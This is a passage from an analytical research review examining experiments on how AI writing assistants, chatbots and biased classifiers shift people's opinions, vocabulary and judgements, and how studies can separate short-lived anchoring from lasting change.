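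Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people putting the AI's views into their own writing. The comparison supports this, but other differences between the two groups could also explain the result. People with the list read it once, at the start, while people with the assistant saw its arguments repeatedly, mid-sentence, and closer to the survey. A stricter control would show people the same suggestions at the same moments without letting them accept any.

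Roughly 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its words. According to Dolan, their attitudes shifted too. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* also includes them among those who shifted. Williams-Ceci's comment to Dolan, that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", is more ambiguous. It could mean that these participants shifted as a group, or only that the average includes them. If they hadn't shifted at all, the other 70% would have had to shift by nearly 0.7 points on average to produce an overall average of almost half a point.

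People who refuse every suggestion are also a self-selected group. In the testing experiment, they were probably less keen on testing than average, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone would tend to hide a shift in their opinions. If they still ended up more favourable than the control group, that would be good evidence that seeing suggestions is enough to change opinions. The researchers' other experiment suited this check better because they had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier and could compare each person's earlier and later views.

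The 1,097 participants in that experiment wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made liberal suggestions on some topics and conservative ones on others. People with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward the side its suggestions favored, while those without it didn't move.

### Warnings that failed

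The four-topic experiment also tested whether knowing about the slant protects people. The researchers warned some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others right after they wrote. Neither message reduced the shift, which surprised the researchers because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

A warning did reduce the AI's influence in a chat. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control brings the benefits its supporters expect. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

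On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by .86 points after the strongest warning, which therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The true percentage may be higher, because only people who agreed at least moderately with the belief took part, and some of them would have given a lower answer the second time anyway. This inflates both drops equally, so the difference of .34 points stays the same but looks like a smaller share of the persuasion.

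The content of the warning seems to matter. A warning about bias against people's own party protected them more than a general message about biases that AI companies try to correct. In the transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. People using autocomplete have nobody to argue with, and simply telling them that the tool is biased may not provoke much resistance.

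The two results might also be closer than they look. A 28% cut in a half-point shift would be only .14 points. If the 1,097 participants formed four equal groups of about 274, and their answers had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be 1.3 × √(2/274), or about .11. Adjusting for participants' earlier opinions would make the estimate more precise, but a reduction of .14 would still be easy to miss.

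### Why opinions might have shifted

Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. When Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about, about 14% mentioned an effect on opinions. For those people alone to produce an average shift of .2 standard deviations, each would have had to move by about 1.4 (.2/.14), which is a large shift to make just to please the researchers. Others may have sensed the aim without naming it. But in the four-topic experiment the warning made the aim nearly explicit, and anyone who wanted to please the researchers would presumably have taken it as a cue to resist.

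People probably wrote much of what they did because it saved effort. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions, and an AI turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, usually by a few words. Some of the paragraphs may have been accurate already, but others probably contained claims the person wouldn't have volunteered.

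Convenience can't explain the survey answers so easily, because one answer takes no more effort than another. Participants in the social media experiment also didn't save much time. Bhat and colleagues found that people with an assistant took 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on the screen for around 110 seconds, but the pauses of people who wrote alone imply that they would have been visible for only 72 seconds if nobody had stopped to read them. Participants therefore seem to have spent around 40 seconds judging the AI's text.

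In that time they may have come across arguments new to them. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 other people right after a similar task, while replaying each person's session on screen. One said of misinformation and hate speech, "I wouldn't have thought of these things". Another had planned a mostly positive essay but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". A third disagreed with a suggestion and wrote about the same subject to argue against it.

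Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the logs by sorting text and suggestions into 20 topics. If a participant saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds of that topic appearing in their essay were 3.97 times as high. Counting only text they wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. These ratios can't show which came first, because the model continued whatever the person was writing. Someone who began with a cousin's experience of bullying would have received suggestions about bullying. The comparison between groups is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone did.

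Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments are the whole explanation. They reason that convincing arguments should work gradually, but the groups differed from the first sentence and the gap didn't grow. This isn't strong evidence, because the model could add its own words from the first sentence onward, and a single good argument can change someone's mind at once. The weaker effect of the fixed list is a better reason for doubt, because its readers saw the AI's arguments too.

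People might also have deferred to the assistant. Only 15% of those it contradicted said that it lacked knowledge or expertise, and one interviewee began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. But participants' comments in the 2023 experiment gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

Writing for one side can change people's opinions without any AI. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories, with 3,822 students in the main analysis. Some spent up to five minutes writing arguments for a policy that students generally oppose, such as higher tuition fees, while others wrote on a neutral subject. The first group then rated the policy more favourably on a nine-point scale, by .26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval .18 to .34). This is close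 to the .19 and .22 that Jakesch and colleagues found, although their participants were free to argue either side.

The result also bears on why writing has this effect. Williams-Ceci mentioned three possibilities to Dolan:

- Cognitive dissonance is discomfort at having contradicted oneself, which people can relieve by changing their opinion.
- Self-perception means that people infer what they think from what they have written.
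- Biased scanning means that after thinking up reasons for one side, people find that those reasons come to mind more easily.

The first two mechanisms should work better when people feel free to refuse, since an essay written under orders is easy to disown. Vaidis and colleagues reminded some students that writing was voluntary and told others to write. The reminder made students feel much freer but made almost no difference to their opinions (2.60 and 2.66 on the nine-point scale). This counts in favour of biased scanning, which doesn't depend on choice. Biased scanning could also explain a shift in opinion among people who accept no suggestions, because weighing a suggestion brings its reasons to mind even if the person rejects it.

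Anchoring would produce similar results over a few minutes. The assistant's phrases are still fresh in people's minds when the survey begins, whether or not they used them. A fixed list would influence people less simply because they read it earlier. People might also know that a suggestion is slanted and still keep thinking about it, which would explain why the warnings failed. The unrelated survey questions weaken this explanation somewhat, but they took up only a short time.

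The experiments don't show how much each process contributes. The idea that people are persuaded by what they write has the best support from outside this research, and saved effort affects the essays more than the opinions. But a short-lived effect of recent text could still account for much of the survey result. Researchers would need to ask people again after a delay to tell whether the change lasts.

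### What random assignment settles

Assigning people to opposed assistants removes shared drift by simple subtraction. Let *b* be the average opinion people would report after writing alone, including any recent change in public opinion. Let *w* be the effect of having any assistant at all, and *k* the effect of its slant. If the two slants are equally strong, the three groups should average

- *b* after writing alone
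- *b* + *w* + *k* with the favourable assistant
- *b* + *w* − *k* with the critical assistant.

The difference between the two assistants is 2*k*, since *b* and *w* cancel out. In the social media experiment this is .22 + .19 = .41 standard deviations, so *k* is about .2. The effect of having any assistant is half the difference between the two shifts, (.22 − .19)/2, or less than .02. Interruptions and the novelty of the tool therefore don't seem to have moved opinions much in either direction.

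The experiment on testing can't separate the two effects this way, because every suggestion favoured testing. Adding a neutral assistant would separate them without assuming that opposite slants are equally strong. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes such a design for gender bias in students' career plans, with one group using a biased assistant, one using a neutral assistant and one using no assistant. Students write in a supervised laboratory so that they can't consult another AI.

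A control group matters even when researchers know everyone's earlier opinion. In the 39-laboratory study, students who wrote on the neutral subject became .47 points more favourable to the policy they had opposed. Their average started at 1.62 on a scale that begins at 1, so their answers had little room to fall. Without this control group, Vaidis and colleagues would have attributed a full point of change to the essays, about twice the real effect.

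Random assignment can't establish that a change in opinion lasts. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they produced was probably temporary, and later sent participants an explanation of the experiment with a balanced overview of the arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured only short-term effects. Measuring opinions weeks before the essay gives a good baseline, but doesn't show what happens to those opinions in the weeks afterward.

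The size of the effect in everyday use is also uncertain. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their assistant a strong slant, and most ordinary assistants are probably less one-sided. But their participants wrote with the assistant once, for about four minutes, while the student with the weekly essays uses one for three months. The effect might grow with repeated suggestions, or the student might learn to ignore them.

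These experiments also can't show convergence that depends on a pair's history, because all the assistants on the same side of an issue were interchangeable. The shift in opinion counts as general movement toward the model, although the researchers chose the model's position.

The logs of the social media experiment are public, so researchers could check whether the sentences a participant wrote alone resemble the suggestions that participant saw more than they resemble the suggestions other participants saw from an assistant on the same side. But each suggestion continued the participant's own text, so the AI adapting to the participant could produce the same result. To rule that out, researchers would have to fix each participant's suggestions before the writing began.

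## Telling a short-lived pull from a lasting change in thinking

Some of the shift in opinion after people wrote with autocomplete may have been anchoring, which psychologists have a simple way to measure.

### Measuring the pull

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the number 10 and 45 among people who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

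The usual index divides the shift in the answers by the distance between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = .36.

A score of 0 means people ignored the number, and 1 means their answers moved as far as the number did. According to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), people typically score around 0.4 to 0.6.

With only one anchor, the researcher needs to know what people would have said without it. In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman used a calibration group, who made the same estimates without seeing an anchor. Suppose a calibration group of classmates estimates that the city loses 20% of its water to leaks. The assistant mentions a figure of 40%, and the student with the weekly essays then guesses 30%. The pull is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5.

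Anchoring can occur without a number from someone else. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. An assistant could presumably shift an estimate in the same way, by changing the order of the steps without giving a figure.

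Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* disputes this explanation, but *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls the anchoring effect itself one of the most widely replicated findings about human decisions.

An AI's estimate, unlike a number from a wheel, may carry information. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate had a weight of about .5 in their final answers. If the AI was about as accurate as they were and made different mistakes, a sensible person would give its estimate half the weight. A strong pull is therefore not always an error, but it is weak evidence of how the same person would judge the next image alone.

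### Five tests

A researcher can take the AI away, wait, change the topic, change the audience, or give other people the same text without the conversation. The explanations predict different results:

| Test | Anchoring | Lasting change in the person | Way of talking kept for this partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI removed, person tested at once | Pull remains | Change remains | Mostly disappears |
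| Person tested weeks later, without the AI | Pull has faded | Change remains | Absent, but returns with the AI |
| New topic | Little or no pull | A general habit remains, an opinion on the old topic may not carry over | Little effect |
| New audience | Pull remains while the text is fresh | Change remains | Disappears |
| Others read the same text | They show the same pull | They change as much if reading is enough, less if interaction matters | They show little effect |

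Removing the AI stops people from copying from the screen but not from memory, and it can also change how they work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some people use GPT-5 on eleven fraction problems, then withdrew it without warning for the last three. These people solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for a control group that worked without AI throughout. The control group lost a panel of worked examples at the same point, so the change of screen alone doesn't explain the gap.

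Other tasks give different results. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), some of the benefit of AI help carried over to follow-up questions that people answered without it, and there was no sign of harm. But the fraction result still matters for tests of convergence, because a student who has just lost the assistant might write a short, careless essay that looks less like the assistant's prose only because the student made less effort. The researcher should record how long people spend and how much they write, and take some form of help away from the control group too.

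Testing after several delays is more useful than testing after one. If the pull on the student's estimate of leakage falls from .5 to .2 after a week and is still .2 after a month, it has probably stopped fading. But each test also reminds the student of the figure, so it's better to test different people after different delays. Students must also stay off the assistant until they are tested, or the researcher will be measuring the effect of a more recent conversation.

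A pull that never fades may show only that the student remembers the number, not that their thinking has changed. Researchers can test this by asking a related question that the assistant never discussed, such as how many homes the city could supply by repairing its pipes. If the student's answer has moved in the direction that 40% leakage implies, the student is using the figure to reason.

To test a new topic, the researcher needs a frozen target on that topic, such as an essay on school meals that the assistant writes before the test and the student never sees. Any similarity between that essay and the student's own can't come from copying. A null result is harder to interpret, because someone can change their mind about water pricing for good without writing any differently about school meals.

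Changing the audience separates habits from conceptual pacts, such as a phrase the student uses with the assistant but not with a professor. It also helps to bring the assistant back at the end of the study. If the student starts writing "the leaky bucket" again after a month away from the assistant, they had kept the phrase in memory.

The text-only control is the hardest to get right. The obvious method is to pair each user with a reader who gets the transcript of that user's conversation, but the replies answer someone else's questions, and the reader may skim them. Asking readers to summarise each reply would keep their attention, but it would also make them rephrase the text, which users may not have done. Alternatively, both groups could get the same prewritten messages, one group during a task and the other as plain reading. This would make the text identical but remove most of the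 interaction, because prewritten messages can't respond to what a user says.

### Measuring thinking apart from wording

People's own reports are a poor measure of lasting influence. In *Stop Writing for Me* (2026), people who had used an AI that asked them questions were later asked whether they recalled its style of questioning or came up with similar questions themselves. Their answers averaged 4.87 out of 7, which the paper treats as evidence of a lasting habit. But people can remember how an assistant asked questions without asking better ones themselves, and the study didn't count the questions they actually asked.

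Opinion questions are more direct, but people may agree with a survey item that repeats the assistant's wording because it sounds familiar. The researcher should phrase items differently from anything the assistant wrote and reverse the direction of some. Asking for a decision also helps. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices*, found that irrelevant anchors had large effects on doctors' and patients' estimates of risk but did not affect which treatments they chose. A student's estimates might likewise move toward the assistant's without changing which policy they would vote for.

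Participants can do a sorting task without writing any sentences. Suppose the student and the assistant each sort five responses to a water shortage into groups: raising prices, rationing garden use, fixing leaks, building a reservoir and paying farmers to use less. The assistant puts prices with payments to farmers, leaks with the reservoir, and rationing by itself. At first the student sorts by who bears the cost, putting prices and rationing in a pile for households and the other three in a pile for the city. Three months later the student has one pile for using less water and one for supplying more.

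Five items make ten pairs. For each pair, the researcher checks whether the student and the assistant agree on keeping the two items together or apart. They agree on six pairs at first and eight at the end, so their agreement score rises from .6 to .8. The student might have learned the same grouping from a textbook, so the researcher needs to compare the score with those of mismatched partners and control groups, as with any measure of wording. Asking which two of three items are most alike gives similar information without forcing people to sort the items into separate groups.

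Labels can still influence the result. If the assistant kept using the phrase "demand side", the student may sort by that phrase without further thought. This is harder to do when the items never came up in the conversations and are described in new words. At some point, the difference between sorting by a label and thinking differently also stops mattering, because a person who can apply "demand side" correctly to unfamiliar policies has learned more than a phrase.

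Researchers can also ask people to pick the strongest arguments from a list. Arguments the assistant used will have an advantage because they are familiar, so the list should include some that it wrote but never showed to anyone. If people begin to prefer those as well, remembering them can't be the reason.

Predictions about new cases are the best test of whether a change goes beyond wording. The student and the assistant might each predict how water use in ten unfamiliar towns would change after a price rise. A student who only remembered a slogan such as "people use less when it costs more" would get many of these right, so the most informative towns are those where the slogan fails. For example, if most households pay a flat fee for water through their rent, a student who reasons like the assistant should predict little change, while one who relies on the slogan should predict a fall.

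### From ChatGPT to a human interviewer

Riedl and colleagues combined two of these tests in an experiment with an empathic and a formal version of ChatGPT. After using one version, the 97 participants talked without the AI to a new listener, an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. They used about three of their own chatbot's words per utterance, a fifth of a word more than they used from the other version.

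"Please" and "response" were common in both versions of the chatbot, so they added about equally to both counts. The difference comes from words such as "regarding", which 32 people saw from the formal chatbot and three from the empathic one, and "sorry", which 35 saw from the empathic chatbot and three from the formal one. Some participants described the chatbot's advice in the interview, but the result held when Riedl and colleagues left those remarks out (*p* = .021).

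A regression that adjusted for utterance length and differences between speakers estimated the increase at 16% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 36%). Riedl and colleagues equate this with roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance. That seems too high, since 16% of about three words is about half a word, and the raw difference is even smaller.

It is much less clear whether this is a change in thinking. Riedl and colleagues argue that the answers reflect how people thought about the task, because the interviewer asked how a team should handle complaints. But someone who answers "first say you're sorry" may have adopted the chatbot's approach or may just remember a word it used often.

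The experiment also had participants write down what strategies a customer service team should adopt, once before using ChatGPT and once after. If the two versions had taught different approaches, the later answers of people with the same version should have been more alike in meaning than those of people picked regardless of version. There was no detectable difference (*p* = .442). Forty variants of a follow-up analysis compared how the answers had shifted. The smallest *p*-value was .043, but about two in forty would fall below .05 by chance, and adjusting for the number of tests raised it to .142.

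The answers were short and people differed a lot, so there could be a modest effect despite this null result. Still, the experiment found evidence that words carried over and none that strategies did. The interview took place right after the task and on the same subject, so people may have reused words because they had just read them.

### Teams with a voice assistant

In the second experiment by Riedl and colleagues, 69 people in 20 teams of three or four had 40 minutes to work out which patterns of gems put a curse on a treasure chest. An "AI Puzzle Master" joined their video call and gave a spoken clue every five to seven minutes. Half the teams got useful clues, and the other half got useless or misleading ones. The AI's voice sounded human to half the teams and robotic to the other half.

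One team called the gems "diamonds" all seven times it mentioned them in the first 15 minutes. Then the assistant called them "gems", and the team used that word all eight times it mentioned them before the next clue. Another team had been calling a curse "heart" or "heartbreak", and ignored the assistant's name for it, "quadruple bypass".

To remove changes that would have happened anyway, Riedl and colleagues compared terms the assistant had just used with terms it hadn't, in the same part of the session. Across all teams, the share of mentions that used the assistant's name for a curse rose by .06 after a clue (*p* < .01). Adding up the coefficients of their most detailed model gives the change for each kind of assistant:

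| Assistant | Change in the share of mentions using its term |
|---|---|
| Human-sounding, helpful | +.15 |
| Human-sounding, unhelpful | +.11 |
| Robotic, helpful | +.06 |
| Robotic, unhelpful | −.01 |

The voice seems to have mattered more than the quality of the clues, although each row is based on only five teams. Riedl and colleagues also report that teams with an unhelpful assistant adopted its terms for minor elements of the puzzle, with a coefficient of .27. But that coefficient is the difference between the unhelpful group, which rose by .11, and the helpful group, which fell by .16.

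The assistant also affected what people talked about, since teams turned to whatever it had just mentioned. This change in attention may have ended when they moved on to another subject.

The researchers measured shared thinking by how closely teammates agreed on survey statements such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks." They report a significant difference between the four conditions, with *F*(3, 65) = 5.5 and *p* = .041. Those figures don't match, because an *F* that large would give a *p* of about .002. The survey also measured only whether teammates saw their team in the same way, not whether they thought like the assistant.

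The clues were recordings and the assistant never answered anyone, so the experiment is close to a text-only test. It suggests that hearing a term can be enough for people to adopt it. Riedl and colleagues think a printed instruction sheet would "probably" have a similar effect. Neither experiment had a group that only read the AI's words, so neither can show whether a real conversation adds anything.

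### Judgements that drifted toward a biased system

Experiments with simpler judgements depend less on wording. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. The correct answer was "more sad" half the time. An image classifier trained on the answers of 50 earlier participants, who had answered "more sad" slightly too often, amplified their bias and labelled about 65% of the sets "more sad".

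Fifty new participants first made 150 judgements alone, then 300 with this AI. For each judgement with the AI, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the answers participants gave before seeing the AI's, because those couldn't have been copied from it. "More sad" made up 49.9% of these at baseline and 56.3% with the AI. The table shows the increase over six blocks of 50 judgements, along with results for groups who saw other people's answers or were misled about whose answers they were seeing.

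| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No reliable increase (51.5% on average) | |

By the last block, participants in the first row had moved about three quarters of the way from their own baseline to the AI's rate: (61.4 − 49.9) / (65.3 − 49.9) = .75. Both the answers and the belief that they came from an AI contributed to this shift. The people whose answers replaced the AI's were less biased than the AI, so the bottom row doesn't show that people in general are less influential than AI.

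The timing is evidence against simple anchoring. If each "more sad" from the AI merely pulled the next judgement towards it, most of the effect should have appeared within the first 50 trials, but there was hardly any effect in those trials. The gradual rise looks more like learning. It is less clear whether people learned to see the faces as sadder or only to say "more sad" when in doubt, which is a reasonable policy for someone who trusts the AI.

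In a second task, people estimated on a continuous scale what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, then saw the answer of an algorithm that overstated it by 25 points on average. In a group of 120 who each worked with three algorithms, the average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7 with the biased one, a pull of only about .08. Another 50 people worked with the biased algorithm alone for five blocks, and their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about a point per block. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two shifts were equally large.

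In the third task, Glickman and Sharot had 100 people choose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men made up 85% of the pictures. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group who saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. So exposure to AI pictures can shift a judgement without any interaction. No participants generated the pictures themselves, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have a larger effect.

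Participants made all these judgements during the sessions with the AI or soon after, and Glickman and Sharot say that how long the bias lasts still needs to be tested.

### Errors that outlasted the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested what happens after people lose an AI's help. Students diagnosed a made-up disease by deciding whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice except on samples with 40% dark cells, where it was always wrong. Students with the AI misjudged 2.21 of ten such samples on average, compared with 0.69 for students without it. In a second experiment, people who had used the AI kept making its error after they lost its help.

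*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports the same test in more detail. Of the 175 students, 59 were told nothing about the AI's accuracy. They misjudged 29% of the critical samples, the kind the AI got wrong, while using the AI and 19% after it was switched off. Samples with 60% dark cells are a good baseline because they were equally hard to judge but the AI had been right about them. The students misjudged 5% of these with the AI and 3% afterwards. The gap between the two kinds of sample therefore fell from 24 percentage points to 16, so about two thirds of the AI's influence remained after it was switched off.

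To test whether the bias carried over to new cases, the researchers added samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The 59 students classified 54% of these in the direction of the AI's error, close to the 50% expected by chance. This result doesn't show whether the students had memorised an answer or some had adopted the AI's rule. If 16% had adopted the rule completely and the rest guessed, the expected figure would be .16 + .84 × .5 = 58%. Both 50% and 58% are within one standard error (nearly six points) of the observed 54%. The 2023 experiments did find that the bias extended to new samples.

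The unaided phase began as soon as the AI was off, so these results rule out copying but not a short-lived influence.

### Days and weeks later

Few experiments have waited longer, and those that did measured something other than similarity to a person's own AI. The most relevant is reported in *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). For a week, 61 students thought of unusual uses for everyday objects and solved product design problems. A randomly chosen half used ChatGPT on the five middle days. Everyone worked without it on the first and last days, and again in a follow-up survey a month after the experiment.

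The students with ChatGPT had more creative ideas while they used it. That advantage was gone on the seventh day, but their ideas remained more alike than the control group's. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the average similarity between students' answers was .35 in the ChatGPT group and .36 in the control group on the first day, and .39 and .33 in the follow-up.

This is the best sign so far of an influence that lasts for weeks without the AI, but the evidence is weak. The follow-up used only one object, a sponge. The 465 pairs of answers came from just 31 people, so the reported *p*-value (*p* ≤ .001) is too low if the analysis treated the pairs as independent. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the ChatGPT group's ideas were more novel at that point. A table shows a significant advantage, but the text reports none.

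The study also compared students with each other, not with ChatGPT. The students may have picked up the model's ideas or just a common way of phrasing an answer, since the measure responds to both. If the effect is real, it looks like general movement toward the model, not convergence specific to each student and their AI.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study, found that a chatbot consistently corrected people's false beliefs while they talked, but with no lasting benefit. If people had also adopted its way of judging claims, they should have become better at telling true from false in new items without its help. Instead, their accuracy on new items right after the conversations fell from week to week (*p* < .001), and more steeply than their accuracy at the start of each session.

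Researchers can also take AI away from people who already use it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) did this and surveyed 442 people two weeks after the break had ended. Those who had given up AI were still less lonely, and there were now significant differences in how competent and autonomous people felt, which there had not been at the end of the break. The trial didn't measure thinking or writing, but the same design would work with essays from before, during and after the break. Participants returned to their usual AI use during those two weeks, so a study of convergence would need to run its main test of unaided work before they regained access.

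## Comparing personalised assistants with generic ones

Taking an assistant away shows what it does for its user, but not whether its information about that user mattered. To find out, a researcher has to give every participant an assistant and personalise only some of the assistants. A generic assistant is the same model with no information about the user and no memory of earlier sessions. If the student with the weekly essays would have written the same way after three months with a generic assistant, the stored history made no difference.

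### Why the researcher should decide who gets which

Large collections of chats may already include both people who use memory and people who don't, so a researcher could compare the two groups. Self-selection is a problem here too, since someone who switches memory on may have liked the assistant's way of writing from the start. Memory also fills up with use, so comparing assistants that have stored a lot with those that have stored little partly compares heavy users with light ones.

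Random assignment removes these differences, except for chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow. It also shows how people write after working with the alternative assistant, which a comparison with pseudo-dyads does not.

People may still not receive what the researcher assigned them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 1,422 people had an assistant that was meant to argue one side of the debate on universal basic income. Only 44% had any conversation in which it did so, and the average was 1.2 per person. If the assistant influenced people only through those conversations, the average effect on the whole group would be less than half the effect on the people who had them, so the small effect is weak evidence about what happens when people discuss the subject with such an assistant. Comparing personalised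 assistants with generic ones raises the same problem if the personalised ones rarely use the information they have about the user.

### What has to be the same for everyone

Both assistants should run on the same version of the same model, with the same instructions apart from the personal information. This is difficult. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people each talked to one of three assistants about their relationships over five days. The control assistant had no memory, the second had summaries of the person's earlier sessions, and the third had a summary of a survey the person had filled in. After the first session, both personalised groups reported being less willing to take the assistant's advice than the control group did, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey.

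But the memory assistant had nothing to remember in the first session, so it differed from the generic one only in its instructions, which already told it how to personalise its replies. Akbulut and colleagues think these instructions may explain the difference. Someone running a one-session trial with only the survey-based and generic assistants could easily have attributed the whole .39 to the personal information.

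Everyone should also discuss the same topics in the same weeks. If a student's profile mentions cycling and cooking, a personalised assistant might fill a discussion of water prices with examples about bicycles and kitchens. Some of the student's later vocabulary would then come from those examples.

The amount of contact with the assistant can differ too. In the experiment in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025), 331 people wrote a marketing campaign for a fictional company selling lab-grown meat. People with a personalised assistant sent about 2.3 fewer messages than those with a generic one. The average was 5.8, so they also received far fewer replies. If they had picked up less of the assistant's style, that might have been because they had read less of its writing.

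Comparing only people who sent the same number of messages wouldn't solve this, because personalisation affects that number. Four messages may be normal with a personalised assistant, but someone who finishes in four with a generic one may be unusually quick or uninterested. It is better to fix the number of exchanges and the approximate length of replies in advance. If the researcher wants people to use the assistant naturally, the measured effect should include any change in the amount of contact that personalisation causes.

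The comparison needs to control for tone as well, because if a personalised assistant is also friendlier than the generic one, the friendliness could easily account for most of the difference between them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied tone and memory independently. They made a model warmer or colder by directly changing its internal activity, and at each of five levels of warmth, some participants had an assistant with memory and others had one without. On a scale from 0 ("more like a tool") to 100 ("more like a friend"), the warmer versions scored 14.5 points higher than the colder ones, while memory added only 3.0 points.

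An assistant that has stored a user's politics may start agreeing with the user, so the researcher should also control which position it takes. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with a version of GPT-5 randomly assigned to argue for or against it. People rated the model as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching its personality (extroverted or introverted) to theirs had little or no effect on these ratings.

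### Giving people someone else's assistant

Even with all this held equal, a personalised assistant differs from a generic one in that it has personal information to draw on and that information is about the user. A swapped-context control separates these differences by giving some users an assistant personalised with another participant's information. This assistant has just as much information and the same instructions to use it, but the information doesn't fit the user.

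With three groups, a researcher can split the effect of personalisation on any outcome *Y* into two parts:

*Y*(own) − *Y*(generic) = [*Y*(own) − *Y*(swapped)] + [*Y*(swapped) − *Y*(generic)].

The first bracket is the effect of the profile matching the person. The second is the effect of the assistant having any profile, whoever it describes. For example, if having any profile makes the replies more concrete, the second bracket includes that effect.

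The swapped group also helps when an assistant may have picked up a habit from its user, as with the semicolons. A frozen target can't fully rule this out. Suppose a student's assistant has the profile of a stranger who opens every argument with an example from history, and the assistant starts doing the same, although the student never has. If the student later opens essays this way more often than students whose assistants had other profiles, the assistant can't have learned the habit from the student.

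Personalising the assistants with a survey makes it easier to freeze the target. Unlike copies with empty memories, copies with different survey profiles may differ from the first day, and the researcher can collect a target from each before anyone has talked to it. However, such a study tests the effect of information about a person rather than the effect of a history shared with them.

The swap has to be hard to notice. If an assistant asks an only child how the talk with their sister went, the participant will notice at once, and the researcher will then be measuring how people react to a malfunctioning assistant. One solution is to remove biographical facts from every profile and keep only style, opinions and preferred ways of explaining things. This also protects people whose profiles are used in strangers' assistants, although they should still consent.

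If the student's assistant received a stranger's summary in week one and then began storing the student's own sessions, it would gradually become personalised to the student. To prevent this, the researcher could replace its memory with the stranger's latest summary before every session. The assistant would still adapt to what the student writes within a session, so the frozen target remains necessary.

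### Checking that the personal information matters

A swapped profile can make a difference only if the assistant uses it. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, checked how far ARC, a voice assistant for older adults, used its profiles. Over three days, 80 people aged 65 to 80 talked with it about subjects such as memory, mood, exercise and their social lives. ARC ran on GPT-4o and had a survey-based profile of each person, along with summaries of related earlier sessions.

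The researchers used sentence embeddings to compare ARC's replies with three texts: the user's own information on the session's subject, other participants' information on the same subject, and the user's own information on other subjects. The replies fitted the user's information on the session's subject 1.81 standard deviations better than their information on other subjects, but only 0.08 standard deviations better than other participants' information on the same subject. The user's own information had a small but reliable advantage over other participants' in three of the six types of session.

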